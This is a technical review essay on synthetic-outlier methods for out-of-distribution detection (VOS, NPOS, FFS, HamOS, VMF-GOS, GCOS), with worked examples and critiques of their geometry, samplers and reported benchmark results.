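Collapse of the training features also doesn't guarantee compact test features. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 do not collapse on test images. VOS fits its Gaussians to training features, so the features of new images from known classes may be more spread out than those Gaussians. A standard deviation only 10% larger than the fitted one would put most of these features farther out than the virtual outliers, as with a class that is broader than the shared covariance.

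### What normalisation removes

Scaling features to length one, as Tao and colleagues do when they compute k-NN distances, removes some of these problems. If two classes have the same spread of directions but one has features twice as long, that class has four times the variance, and normalisation removes the difference. This may explain why normalisation brought the class variances closer together in all the networks in the table except augreg. Normalisation also reduced the heavy tails.

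The length of a feature vector can also contain useful information, which normalisation discards. For the augreg network, whose feature norms were already regular, normalisation raised FPR95 on NINCO from 31.3% to 35.7%. It raised FPR95 from 24.2% to 28.9% for a larger network trained with the same recipe.

Normalising features doesn't make their spread equal in all directions. Müller and Hein compared the Mahalanobis detector on normalised features with k-NN distance, which also uses normalised features but weights all directions equally. Averaged over the 44 networks and five OOD datasets, FPR95 was 34.9% for the Mahalanobis detector and 48.9% for k-NN distance. The covariance therefore seems to be useful even when the features are not exactly Gaussian. NPOS does not use it to rank features or to shape the noise it adds, which is equal in size in every direction. A von Mises-Fisher distribution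 also assumes equal spread around each class mean.

### Distances on a high-dimensional sphere

In high dimensions, the distances between random points on a sphere are all similar. For two random unit vectors in D dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D. Most distances are therefore close to √2, or 1.41:

| Dimension D | Middle 95% of distances |
|---|---|
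| 3 | 0.32 to 1.97 |
| 128 | 1.29 to 1.53 |
| 512 | 1.35 to 1.47 |
| 2,048 | 1.38 to 1.44 |

Unlike uniformly random features, real features form classes and vary mainly in a smaller number of directions, so their distances differ more than the table suggests. But the effect in the table still occurs within a class if its features vary in many directions. Let r and R be the distances of two features from the class mean. Their deviations from the mean are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between the features is about r² + R². Since r is the same in all of the first feature's distances, its k-NN distance mainly reflects how far it is from the class mean.

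In high dimensions, if a class is a single cluster, NPOS with a small k ranks features much as a round Gaussian would, as it did earlier with a neighbourhood of half the class. If most features in the class are 0.5 from the mean, a feature at 0.5 is about 0.71 from the others, while one at 0.6 is about 0.78 from them. The second feature therefore counts as more isolated, whatever its direction from the mean. A small k can still detect separate clumps, because features in the same clump deviate from the class mean in similar directions.

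### Uneven classes

k-NN distance also depends on how many features a class has. With more features to choose from, the k-th nearest one is closer, even if the shape of the class is the same. This would matter if the sampler searched all training features together, as the general formula of Tao and colleagues does, and the classes had different sizes.

Suppose two classes have the same round Gaussian shape in many dimensions, one with 5,000 feature vectors and the other with 500, and k is 50. The k-NN distance is then the distance within which 1% of the common class lies, or 10% of the rare class. As a result, the average k-NN distance is higher in the rare class, by about 1.8 times the standard deviation of k-NN distances within one class. This ratio does not depend on the dimension, because the shift and the standard deviation shrink at the same rate as the dimension grows.

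If the sampler selected the most isolated 5% of all 5,500 features, about 190 of the 275 seeds would come from the rare class, which has 9% of the features. Most of the outliers would surround this class, although its features are no more unusual for their class than the common class's features are for theirs.

NPOS avoids most of this bias by keeping queues of equal length and selecting the same number of seeds from each class. But a rare class's queue contains more repeated images than the others, and with a small k these repeats could make the class look denser than it is. Neither bias would show up much in the classification experiments, because CIFAR's classes are balanced and ImageNet's are nearly balanced.

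Detectors that use k-NN distance as their test score, such as SIREN, can have the same bias if they search all training features together. On a driving dataset with far more cars than trains, an ordinary train would have a larger k-NN distance than an equally ordinary car. With one threshold for all classes, the detector would flag a larger share of trains than cars as unknown.

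## Whether unfamiliar inputs land where the outliers were placed

Where an encoder maps an unfamiliar image, such as a photograph of a moose, depends on how the network processes inputs unlike its training data. The sampler uses only known data, so even a perfect model of the known features would not reveal this position. The unfamiliar feature may fall inside the cluster of a known class, closer to the origin, between the clusters, or far beyond them. VOS places its outliers in a thin shell around each class, which need not include any of these locations.

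### An example with two clusters

Suppose features have two dimensions. Class A has its mean at (6, 0) and class B at (0, 6), both with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. The VOS outliers then lie about 2.15 from each mean. The last layer uses x as the logit of A and y as the logit of B, so the energy is −log(eˣ + eʸ), and a threshold of about −5.2 accepts 95% of the known features.

| Unfamiliar feature | Position | Energy | Detector's decision | Training samples nearby |
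|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6.2, 0.3) | Inside A | −6.20 | Accept | Real features of A |
| (0.3, 0.3) | Near the origin | −0.99 | Reject | None |
| (3, 3) | Between A and B | −3.69 | Reject | None |
| (14, 0) | Far beyond A | −14.00 | Accept | None |

At (6.2, 0.3), the uncertainty loss makes detection harder because real features of A surround the point and the ID term lowers their energy. No training samples lie near the other three points, so their energies depend on last-layer weights learned from samples elsewhere. The extrapolated energies are right near the origin and between the clusters, but badly wrong at (14, 0). The cosine score in NPOS, with prototypes along the two axes, would separate the four points in the same way.

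The energy score also cannot close a boundary around a class when the last layer is linear, however densely the outliers surround the class. Each logit is a linear function of the feature and log Σ exp is convex, so the energy halfway between two features is at least the average of their energies. A detector that rejects two features therefore also rejects every point on the straight line between them. A's mean lies between the outliers at (3.85, 0) and (8.15, 0), so a detector that rejected both would also reject the mean. The detector in the example rejects the inner outlier, which has an energy of −3.87, and accepts the outer one, which has an energy of −8.15.

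### Features inside a known cluster

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) discuss feature collapse, in which an encoder maps OOD inputs into regions of feature space that ID features occupy. They trained networks on a mixture of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as OOD data. They then fitted a Gaussian to the features of each digit class and compared the resulting densities for digits and clothing. The densities overlapped for two older architectures, LeNet and VGG-16, but not for a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. The overlap is consistent with collapse but could also come from a poor Gaussian fit, because two features can have the same density without being in the same place.

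*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) attributes collapse to classifiers that learn to discard much of their input and become insensitive to changes in the discarded part. Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process on top of a neural network's features, and its objective directly encourages collapse, according to *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021).

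No sampler can help separate OOD inputs from ID inputs when the encoder maps both to the same features. If 40% of OOD inputs have features distributed exactly like ID features, any score computed from those features accepts 95% of them at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so FPR95 is at least 38%. Only a change to the encoder can help, and in VOS the outlier term does not update the encoder directly. This overlap, known as feature collapse, would explain why VOS had no measurable effect on near-OOD benchmarks, although those results don't show where the features were.

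The usual countermeasure is to require distances between features to reflect distances between inputs:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂),

where f is the encoder, d is a distance between inputs, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart. Residual connections help with this because they add a layer's input x to its output g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor c below 1, the sum keeps two inputs at least 1 − c times as far apart as they were. Spectral normalisation is meant to control c, but Mukhoti and colleagues set its limit to 3 in the digit experiment, too high for this guarantee, so the success there is an empirical result.

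The lower bound also can't hold for every possible image. At best, it holds for the images that matter. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a continuous function that maps them to a few hundred features must give some different images the same features.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested each ingredient separately, scoring inputs by the density of their features. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over 25 runs. Unlike VGG-16, WideResNet has residual connections.

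| Network | Spectral normalisation | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | No | 96.08 | 90.94 | 87.54 | 78.13 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 97.86 | 91.34 | 87.53 | 83.13 |
| VGG-16 | No | 89.25 | 86.55 | 75.65 | 74.32 |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 89.62 | 86.37 | 75.99 | 74.06 |

Spectral normalisation makes almost no difference to VGG-16. On WideResNet it adds five points in the last column and less than two elsewhere. The architectures differ by more than this, between 4 and 12 points without spectral normalisation. Residual connections probably account for part of the gap, but WideResNet also classifies more accurately, by almost seven points on CIFAR-100. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) also attributes most of the protection against collapse to residual connections.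 Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse in those experiments, and some features irrelevant to the classes still disappeared completely.

Residual connections only partly solve the problem. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-O, which contains images from other classes, chosen because a classifier confidently mistook them for known ones. The density score had an AUROC of 59.44% for a ResNet-50 and 63.15% for a wider version, compared with 51.73% for VGG-16. The energy score did no better than 54.92% on any of the three.

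Keeping inputs apart also conflicts with making classes compact. If K_L is greater than zero, two different pictures of a dog can't have the same feature. Neural collapse and the compact embedding loss in NPOS push instead towards features that retain only the class. This makes the known clusters easier to surround with outliers, but it may also remove whatever distinguishes a fox from a dog.

### Features that shrink towards the origin

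Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found instead that predictions tended towards a constant as inputs moved further from the training data. This constant was usually close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training set.

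They tested image and text models on eight datasets with three loss functions. To measure how far each test set was from the training data, they trained a small model to tell the two apart. The more easily it could do so, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to fool a network, were an exception.

To find the cause, Kang and colleagues rotated or added noise to MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images and measured the squared length of Wφ, where φ is the feature entering a layer and W is the layer's weight matrix. In the later layers, this length fell steadily as the distortion increased. A smaller share of φ also lay in the directions that W amplifies most. With less signal from the input, the fixed biases determine more of the output.

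A feature vector φ can be long even when Wφ is short, if φ points in directions that W maps close to zero. "Near the origin" therefore describes what the classifier receives, and not necessarily φ itself. In NPOS, the cosine score would also fall for such a feature.

Kang and colleagues also analysed a simplified two-class ReLU network. When such a network is deep and wide enough, training drives each weight matrix towards rank one, so that it responds to only one direction. If a feature has almost no component along that direction in even one layer, the network produces almost no output. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that this happens to OOD features. Their measurements support the hypothesis, but the theorem does not establish it.

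These results do not contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues about confidence far from the data, because distorted photographs still have bounded pixel values.

VOS places its outliers around the class means, so it does not target the region near the origin. In the example, (0.3, 0.3) is about 3.6 from the nearest part of either shell. However, the energy score can reject features near the origin without virtual outliers. If Wφ is zero in the last layer, the logits equal the biases, and with ten classes and zero biases the energy is −log 10, or −2.30. The CIFAR-10 picture in the test by Liu and colleagues had an energy of −11.19, so a threshold suited to such pictures would reject a feature at the origin. By contrast, Müller and Hein found a Mahalanobis detector that accepted the zero vector.

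Kang and colleagues changed the appearance of the inputs but not the set of labels. A heavily distorted car may lose the patterns the network responds to, while a clear photograph of a fox contains many of the patterns of a dog. Shrinking features are therefore better evidence about corrupted or very unusual images than about new classes similar to the known ones.

### Between the clusters and far beyond them

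Between clusters, the shape of the energy function helps the detector. The outliers of A and B that face each other lie at about (4.48, 1.52) and (1.52, 4.48), both with an energy of −4.53. The detector rejects both, so it must also reject (3, 3), halfway between them. Here a few outliers close to the classes are enough to make the detector reject inputs in a region where the sampler places no outliers.

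This guarantee covers only the space between rejected points. The energy keeps falling beyond the outermost outliers, so the detector accepts (14, 0). A nonlinear classifier that takes the whole feature vector could draw a closed boundary around each class, but it could still fail far outside the shell in the same way as Rashid and colleagues' toy network.

In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) make a similar criticism of VOS. In a UMAP plot of learned features, the VOS outliers stay near the edges of the clusters, including the edges between classes. Their sampler is meant to place outliers on the far sides of neighbouring clusters, where a classifier can confidently assign an outlier to the nearest class. UMAP distorts distances, so the plot is weak evidence about how far out either set of outliers lies.

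They also compared VOS with ordinary training on four datasets whose OOD images closely resemble the known ones. Both methods use the energy score.

| ID data | OOD data | FPR95, ordinary (%) | FPR95, VOS (%) | AUROC, ordinary (%) | AUROC, VOS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Digits in the wrong colours | 32.50 | 18.50 | 85.60 | 94.71 |
| Ten dog breeds | Five other breeds | 80.00 | 5.00 | 88.35 | 99.25 |
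| Intact industrial parts | Defective parts | 27.69 | 70.77 | 94.86 | 80.37 |
| Retinas graded for diabetic disease | Other eye diseases | 81.50 | 80.00 | 69.74 | 70.52 |

VOS nearly solves detection for dogs but makes it much worse for defective parts. A scratched screw looks almost the same as an intact one, so its feature may lie within the known cluster, where a shell of outliers can't help. That alone would not explain why VOS makes detection worse. Perhaps the uncertainty loss also led the encoder to discard small details such as scratches, but Karzanov and Detyniecki did not measure where the OOD features were.

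The numbers are also uncertain. Both FPR95 values for dogs are multiples of 5%, which suggests a test on about 20 unfamiliar images, although 856 were available. Karzanov and Detyniecki's own method has an FPR95 of 0% on dogs in the main comparison but averages 24% over five random seeds, and the VOS results may vary as much.

### Outliers inside the training data

A sampler can also place outliers within the training data. Huang and colleagues, who use NPOS for continual learning in *OVOR*, note that NPOS can do this but don't report how often. Training on such outliers pushes the classifier to raise the energy of a region where real features should have low energy.

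*OVOR* limits the damage from each misplaced outlier by using the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. It penalises outliers with an energy below −3 and real features with an energy above −24. An outlier among the real features may have an energy of −24, which is 21 below its threshold, while a better-placed one at −5 is only 2 below. A squared penalty would push the misplaced outlier's energy upwards 10.5 times as hard as the other's. The Huber loss, with the settings *OVOR* uses, pushes both equally hard.

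On ImageNet-R, training with outliers raised accuracy by 2.3 points with the Huber loss but by only 0.4 with the squared penalty, so the choice of penalty accounts for most of the gain. This does not prove that misplaced outliers caused the problem, because the Huber loss also limits the influence of real features with unusually high energy. The Huber loss also leaves every outlier in place, so those inside a cluster still push in the wrong direction, though less strongly. The sampler could instead discard every outlier whose k-NN distance is within the range of the real features.

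Some of these outliers may only appear to be inside. Huang and colleagues use a ViT-B network, whose features have 768 dimensions, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension has a norm of about 28. With 20 classes in each group, the logits depend on at most 20 directions, and the noise in those directions has a norm of only about 4.5. An outlier can therefore be far from every real feature and still have nearly the same energy as its seed. A filter based on k-NN distance would keep such an outlier.

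### Whether the outliers have to resemble real OOD data

A defender of virtual outliers can reply that the outliers don't need to resemble anything the model will later encounter. If they tighten the boundary around the known classes, the detector will reject whatever falls outside it, whether a moose or a street light. Huang and colleagues describe the purpose of their outliers this way.

The results of *OVOR* are consistent with this view. Its outlier loss improved average accuracy by 0.1 to 6.6 points in all 16 combinations of four training methods and four datasets. The noise scale hardly affected accuracy. Plain Gaussian noise also helped object detectors, although there is no evidence that it resembles the features of real objects.

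But these results may have another explanation. The term for real features requires each part of *OVOR*'s classifier to give its own classes an energy below −24, which could reduce confusion between groups even without outliers. The energy target for outliers, −3, is about what 20 logits of zero would give, so it may simply stop each part from giving high scores by default. Huang and colleagues did not test the term for real features alone. They also measured classification accuracy among known classes, which can improve without any change in OOD detection.

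The argument works only if the boundary closes around the data. The energy score with a linear last layer can't produce such a boundary, and the cosine score leaves each class open in the direction of its prototype. A k-NN score gives a closed boundary without virtual outliers. In the two-cluster example, it would reject (0.3, 0.3), (3, 3) and (14, 0), which are all much farther from the training features than those features are from each other. Even a closed boundary would accept (6.2, 0.3).

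A direct test would measure the distance from each real OOD feature in a trained network to the nearest virtual outlier and to the nearest known feature. If OOD inputs don't need to resemble the virtual outliers to be detected, then among OOD features equally far from the known data, those far from every virtual outlier should be as easy to detect as those close to one. Mukhoti et al. and Kang et al. studied OOD features in networks trained without virtual outliers. Huang et al. and Karzanov and Detyniecki trained with virtual outliers but judged them by accuracy and detection scores.

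The test also needs two controls. One run should keep the loss on real features but omit the virtual outliers, to show how much they contribute. Another should move the outliers to different directions while keeping their number and their distance from the known data the same. If detection worsens mainly for OOD features in the directions the outliers no longer cover, the location of the outliers matters. That would be a good reason to cover more of the space, as the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler is meant to do.

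## Later samplers and what they repair

Later methods still train on synthetic features but replace the samplers of VOS and NPOS. One uses a flow network to model all classes at once, another uses a Markov chain to explore the space between pairs of classes, and two from 2026 change how the sampler sets the distance between an outlier and its class. Most of these methods also change the loss or the test score, so only a few experiments isolate the new sampler's effect.

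### One density for all classes

VOS checks a draw only against the Gaussian of its own class, so an outlier of one class can land among the features of another. *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues, 2023) fits a single density to the features of all classes. Its method, Flow Feature Synthesis (FFS), drops VOS's assumptions that each class is Gaussian and that all classes share a covariance. FFS keeps the energy-based loss and test score of VOS, which makes the two methods easier to compare.

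The density comes from a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network f that maps each feature h to a vector z = f(h) of the same length. Training adjusts f until these vectors look like draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of a feature is then given by

log p(h) = log N(f(h); 0, I) + log |det J(h)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The determinant accounts for stretching. If f squeezes a large region of feature space into a small region around some z, the density in the large region is low.

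For example, suppose one-dimensional features form two equal clusters around −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The flow that fits them maps 0, midway between them, to z = 0, where the standard Gaussian has its peak. But the slope of f there is only 0.0007, so the density at 0 is about 1,500 times lower than at the centre of either cluster. A sampler that ranks draws by p can therefore find outliers between classes as well as outside them.

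To create outliers, FFS draws vectors z from the standard Gaussian, runs the flow backwards to turn them into features, and keeps the least likely ones. Kumar and colleagues tested keeping different numbers of outliers out of 200 sampled features (VOS samples 10,000 per class). Detection got worse as they kept more.

This is selection by rank, as in VOS. Kumar and colleagues also tried an actual likelihood threshold, moving outliers down the gradient of log p until their average log-likelihood is no higher than that of the least likely real feature. They call this Langevin dynamics, although the printed update has no noise term. This variant did worse than ranking. The threshold applies only to the average, so some outliers can stay inside the data while others move far away.

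The choice of flow also matters. Kumar and colleagues tested four flows and chose Glow. Two of the others, NICE and GIN, each have a constant Jacobian determinant, so the density of a feature depends only on the length of z. Their high-density region is therefore always one connected piece, however many classes there are. With COCO as OOD data, FPR95 was 48.23% for NICE and 48.31% for GIN. RealNVP and Glow, whose determinants vary, had lower rates of 45.76% and 44.15%.

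Unlike VOS, FFS lets the outlier loss change the sampler. The loss rewards the flow for producing high-energy features, which the detector already recognises easily. A likelihood term pulls the flow back towards the data, but its weight is 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for the outlier loss.

The most useful comparison includes a version of VOS that keeps the Gaussians but rejects an outlier if its density is higher under any other class than under its own. All three detectors use PASCAL VOC as ID data and a RegNet backbone. In each pair of numbers, the first is for COCO and the second is for OpenImages.

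| Sampler | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 48.22 / 52.74 | 89.04 / 85.97 | 2.43 |
| VOS with the check | 45.59 / 47.96 | 89.40 / 87.19 | 7.38 |
| FFS | 44.15 / 45.08 | 89.71 / 88.29 | 2.18 |

The check alone gives more than 60% of FFS's gain in FPR95 and just over half of its gain in AUROC, so much of the improvement does not require a flow. The size of this effect is surprising, because an outlier in 1,024 dimensions should rarely land closer to another class than to its own. Either some PASCAL VOC classes overlap considerably in feature space, or part of the gain is variation between runs. Du and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 48.33% for VOS on OpenImages with this backbone, 4.4 points better than in the table. FFS's FPR95 is lower than their figures by 3.6 points on COCO and 3.3 on OpenImages.

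With a ResNet-50 backbone, FFS lowers FPR95 on COCO from 49.67% to 43.12%, but also raises mean average precision on the known classes from 48.9% to 51.7%. VOS barely changes this precision, so the two detectors may differ in more than their samplers.

FFS also works on video datasets without using neighbouring frames. With BDD100K as ID data and nuImages as OOD data, it has an FPR95 of 76.68%, compared with 79.75% for STUD, and trains in 2.7 hours instead of 11. With YouTube-VIS and COCO, its AUROC is 1.6 points higher than STUD's but its FPR95 is 1.9 points worse.

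### Chains that start between two classes

NPOS takes one noisy step from an isolated feature of a single class. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces HamOS, which starts halfway between two classes and takes a series of connected steps. Like NPOS, HamOS measures isolation by k-NN distance, but it does not assume that useful outliers lie close to isolated training features.

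A projection head maps each image to a vector of 128 numbers for CIFAR or 256 for ImageNet, scaled to length one. For a pair of classes u and v, HamOS measures how isolated a point z is by

P(z) = ½ [d_u(z) + d_v(z)],

where d_u(z) is the distance from z to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored vectors of class u. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a general method for drawing samples from a density known only up to a constant factor, here P. It treats z as the position of a ball that rolls over a landscape of height U(z) = −log P(z), so the low ground is far from both classes.

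The chain starts at the midpoint b = (μ_u + μ_v)/‖μ_u + μ_v‖, where μ_u and μ_v are the class prototypes. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw a momentum q from a standard Gaussian and remove the part that points off the sphere: q ← q − z(zᵀq).
2. Push the momentum downhill for half a step: q ← q − (ε/2)(I − zzᵀ)∇U(z), where ε is the step size.
3. Move along the great circle in the direction of q: z ← z cos(ε‖q‖) + (q/‖q‖) sin(ε‖q‖). Then turn q so that it stays tangent to the sphere.
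4. Push the momentum downhill for another half step, using the slope at the new position.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 twice more.
6. Compute the total energy H = U(z) + ‖q‖²/2 and accept the new point with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)).
7. Reject the point regardless of step 6 if it is too likely to be ID.

The chain runs for five rounds and collects its position after each one, whether or not it accepts the new point. HamOS pairs every class with its four nearest classes, which gives up to 20 outliers per class in each training iteration.

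In step 7, HamOS estimates the density of each class by placing a von Mises-Fisher kernel with concentration κ = 2 on every stored vector. It rejects a new point if the point's log-density exceeds the midpoint's by more than δ = 0.1. For a very compact class, log-density is κ times the cosine to the class direction plus a constant, so the point's cosine may exceed the midpoint's by at most δ/κ = 0.05. With ten evenly spread classes, the midpoint is 48° from its two classes, and the check rejects points closer than about 44° to any class. *OVOR* instead keeps misplaced outliers and only limits their influence on the loss.

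### How far the chains travel

The published settings imply very long steps. In 128 dimensions, a standard Gaussian momentum has a length of about 11.3, so with ε = 0.1 each move covers 1.13 radians, or 65°. The three moves of a round cover 194°, more than half of a great circle. The slope of U changes the momentum by only a few per cent, so the direction is almost random. The first outlier would be about 166° from the midpoint, the second about 19° and the third about 156°.

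Sampling these points does not explore the space between two classes. If the momentum had length one, a round would cover 17°, and all five outliers would typically stay within about 40° of the midpoint. This smaller spread would fit the method's purpose much better, so the code may scale the momentum differently from the printed algorithm.

A chain that ran for a long time wouldn't stay between the classes either. For ten compact classes, P is 0.82 at the midpoint and 1.83 on the opposite side of the sphere, which is only 2.2 times as high. Almost all of the surface of a 128-dimensional sphere is close to 90° from both classes, so the samples would be nearly uniform over the sphere. HamOS therefore relies on stopping early, and its outliers depend on the step size and number of rounds at least as much as on P.

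For ImageNet, k is 100 and each class has only 100 stored vectors. The k-th nearest neighbour is then the farthest vector in the class, so the distance to it is a poor measure of local density.

The outlier loss has a separate problem. HamOS minimises

L = (1/C) Σⱼ log pⱼ,

averaged over the outliers, where pⱼ is the softmax probability of class j and C is the number of classes. The stated aim is to make an outlier unlikely under every class, but the probabilities must add up to one. With two classes, probabilities of 50% and 50% give L = −0.69, while 99% and 1% give −2.31. The printed loss therefore rewards a confident assignment to one class, the opposite of what Outlier Exposure does. The code may use the opposite sign.

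### What HamOS gained

The HamOS experiments fine-tuned pretrained networks for 20 epochs with each method. The table gives FPR95 and then AUROC, both in per cent and averaged over five OOD datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 42.37 / 91.42 | 58.55 / 81.40 | 45.96 / 87.92 |
| NPOS | 14.39 / 96.61 | 51.41 / 81.02 | 50.41 / 83.45 |
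| CIDER | 16.28 / 95.76 | 49.64 / 81.77 | 46.31 / 84.88 |
| HamOS | 10.48 / 97.11 | 46.68 / 83.64 | 44.59 / 88.59 |

The claimed improvements in FPR95, 27.17% on CIFAR-10 and 5.96% on CIFAR-100, are relative. They correspond to 3.9 percentage points over NPOS on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 points over CIDER on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 gap is more than four times the standard deviation of either method, while the CIFAR-100 gap is less than twice CIDER's standard deviation of 1.8 points. On ImageNet, HamOS beats VOS by 1.4 points and the best baseline, a multi-prototype method called PALM, by 1.0 point.

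CIDER is the fairest baseline for judging HamOS's sampler, because HamOS uses CIDER's loss for real features and both methods learn features on a sphere. HamOS's FPR95 is lower than CIDER's by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. But HamOS also trains a classification layer with cross-entropy, so the outliers may not account for the whole difference.

VOS does badly on CIFAR-10 in these experiments. Its FPR95 has a standard deviation of 21 points, and its average is no better than the plain energy score's 41.85%. NPOS does much better than VOS on CIFAR-10 but is 4.5 points worse on ImageNet in both metrics. Tao and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 500 epochs, so a short fine-tuning run may not show how well NPOS can perform.

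The same experiments measured where OOD images landed on the sphere with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The average cosine between an OOD feature and its nearest class direction corresponds to an angle of 59° for CIDER, 71° for NPOS and 79° for HamOS. The class directions in HamOS are on average 86° apart, so the midpoints where its chains start are about 43° from the two nearest classes, much closer than typical OOD features. These OOD images were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, and near-OOD images may behave differently. On near-OOD tests, HamOS beat all the baselines with CIFAR-10 as ID data, but no method was clearly best with CIFAR-100.

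### A ring around each class direction

Rare classes make both density estimation and detection harder, because a detector can easily misclassify an unusual example of a rare class as OOD. *VMF-GOS* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses datasets in which class sizes fall steeply from the most common class to the rarest. It replaces the Gaussian in VOS with a von Mises-Fisher distribution for each class, so each class has its own concentration κ instead of a shared covariance. It also creates the same number of outliers for every class.

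The sampler doesn't need a search. It picks a random direction v perpendicular to the class direction μ and returns

z = tμ + √(1 − t²) v,

where t is the cosine of the angle between the outlier and the class direction. To choose t, Peng and colleagues use the quantity ξ = 2κ(1 − t). They argue that for real features in d dimensions, ξ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom. The sampler draws ξ uniformly from the range between two and three standard deviations above the mean of that distribution, then sets t = 1 − ξ/(2κ). The outliers form a ring around the class direction.

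The derivation uses the small-angle approximation of the cosine, which in high dimensions requires κ to be much larger than d. The next table compares the approximation with the exact von Mises-Fisher distribution for d = 128. If the approximation were accurate, the last column would always read 2 to 3.

| κ | Typical angle of real features | Angle of the ring | Ring's distance from the mean cosine, in exact standard deviations |
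|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 66° | 104° to 111° | 9.7 to 11.5 |
| 128 | 52° | 68° to 72° | 5.1 to 6.5 |
| 256 | 39° | 46° to 49° | 3.4 to 4.5 |
| 512 | 28° | 32° to 34° | 2.6 to 3.7 |
| 1,280 | 18° | 20° to 21° | 2.2 to 3.3 |

The approximation is good when κ is ten times d but poor when κ equals d. At κ = 64, the ring is on the opposite side of the sphere from its class. When κ is below about 44, the formula gives impossible cosines, below −1.

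The error is moderate for compact features. In the HamOS experiments, CIFAR-10 test features were about 35° from their class directions, which corresponds to κ ≈ 320 in 128 dimensions. The ring would then lie at 41° to 43°, or 3.1 to 4.2 standard deviations out.

Rare classes have too few images to estimate κ accurately. Peng and colleagues make the most common class a hundred times as large as the rarest, so with CIFAR-100 the rarest class has only five training images. Five vectors lie closer to their own average than new vectors from the same class do, so the estimate of κ is too high. If the true κ is 320, a direct estimate from five images would be about 420, which puts the ring at 36° to 38°. A typical new image of the class would be 38° from the estimated direction, so about half of the new images would lie beyond the ring, even though the method is meant to protect rare classes. Estimating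 κ with different augmented copies of the images, or with information from other classes, could reduce this error.

### Results on long-tailed data

Peng and colleagues do not compare their sampler with VOS or NPOS. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, their method averages 91.65% AUROC, below the 92.87% of EAT, which trains with real outlier images. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, it reaches 77.05%, above the 76.25% of PATT, the best of the methods that use real outliers. It also classifies the known images more accurately than PATT, at 51.0% against 50.1%.

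The results behind the CIFAR-100 average differ widely between test sets. AUROC is 98.38% on house numbers, compared with 83.11% for EAT, but it is nine to ten points lower than EAT's on textures and on the scenes of Places365. Peng and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class when they compute FPR95, so their FPR95 values cannot be compared with those in the other tables.

Their ablations do not isolate the sampler's effect. The main loss pulls real features together and pushes them away from the outliers, and every run that uses this loss includes the outliers. Adding a VOS-style energy loss on the same outliers raises AUROC by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100.

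The choice of test score matters more. The headline results use ODIN, which slightly changes each test image before computing its score. On CIFAR-100, the sampler and losses together raise AUROC from 71.52% to 77.05% with ODIN, but lower it from 71.53% to 70.29% with the plain energy score.

### Low-variance directions and a measured distance

VOS and VMF-GOS both use a theoretical distribution to set how far out an outlier should be. Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis (GCOS), by Karzanov and Detyniecki, uses a measured distribution instead, and replaces random directions with directions in which real features hardly vary.

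It finds these directions by principal component analysis, which describes the spread of a class by a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by variance. GCOS sets aside the leading directions that together account for 90% of the variance. The others are the low-variance directions. An outlier is then

z = μ + αv,

where μ is the class mean, v is a low-variance direction and α is the distance to move. If a class varies widely in colour and hardly at all in some other property, GCOS changes the other property.

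The rule for α comes from conformal prediction, which judges how unusual a new example is by comparing its score with those of held-out examples. Suppose a class has 600 held-out features. GCOS computes their Mahalanobis distances and finds the 95th percentile, which 30 features exceed, and the 99th, which 6 exceed. Because the distance increases with α, a binary search can find the α that reaches each percentile. GCOS then picks a random α between those two values.

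Conformal prediction guarantees error rates if the held-out and new examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Karzanov and Detyniecki point out that the guarantee fails during training because the held-out features influence the network through the outliers, so they use the percentiles only as a heuristic.

GCOS also sets its two percentiles too low, because it fits the mean and covariance to the same held-out features whose distances it then measures. With 600 Gaussian features in 128 dimensions, the percentiles would be about 12.3 and 12.8. A new feature from the same class would typically be at a distance of 12.8, so about half of new features would exceed the "99th percentile". Estimating the covariance on one half of the held-out set and the percentiles on the other would fix this.

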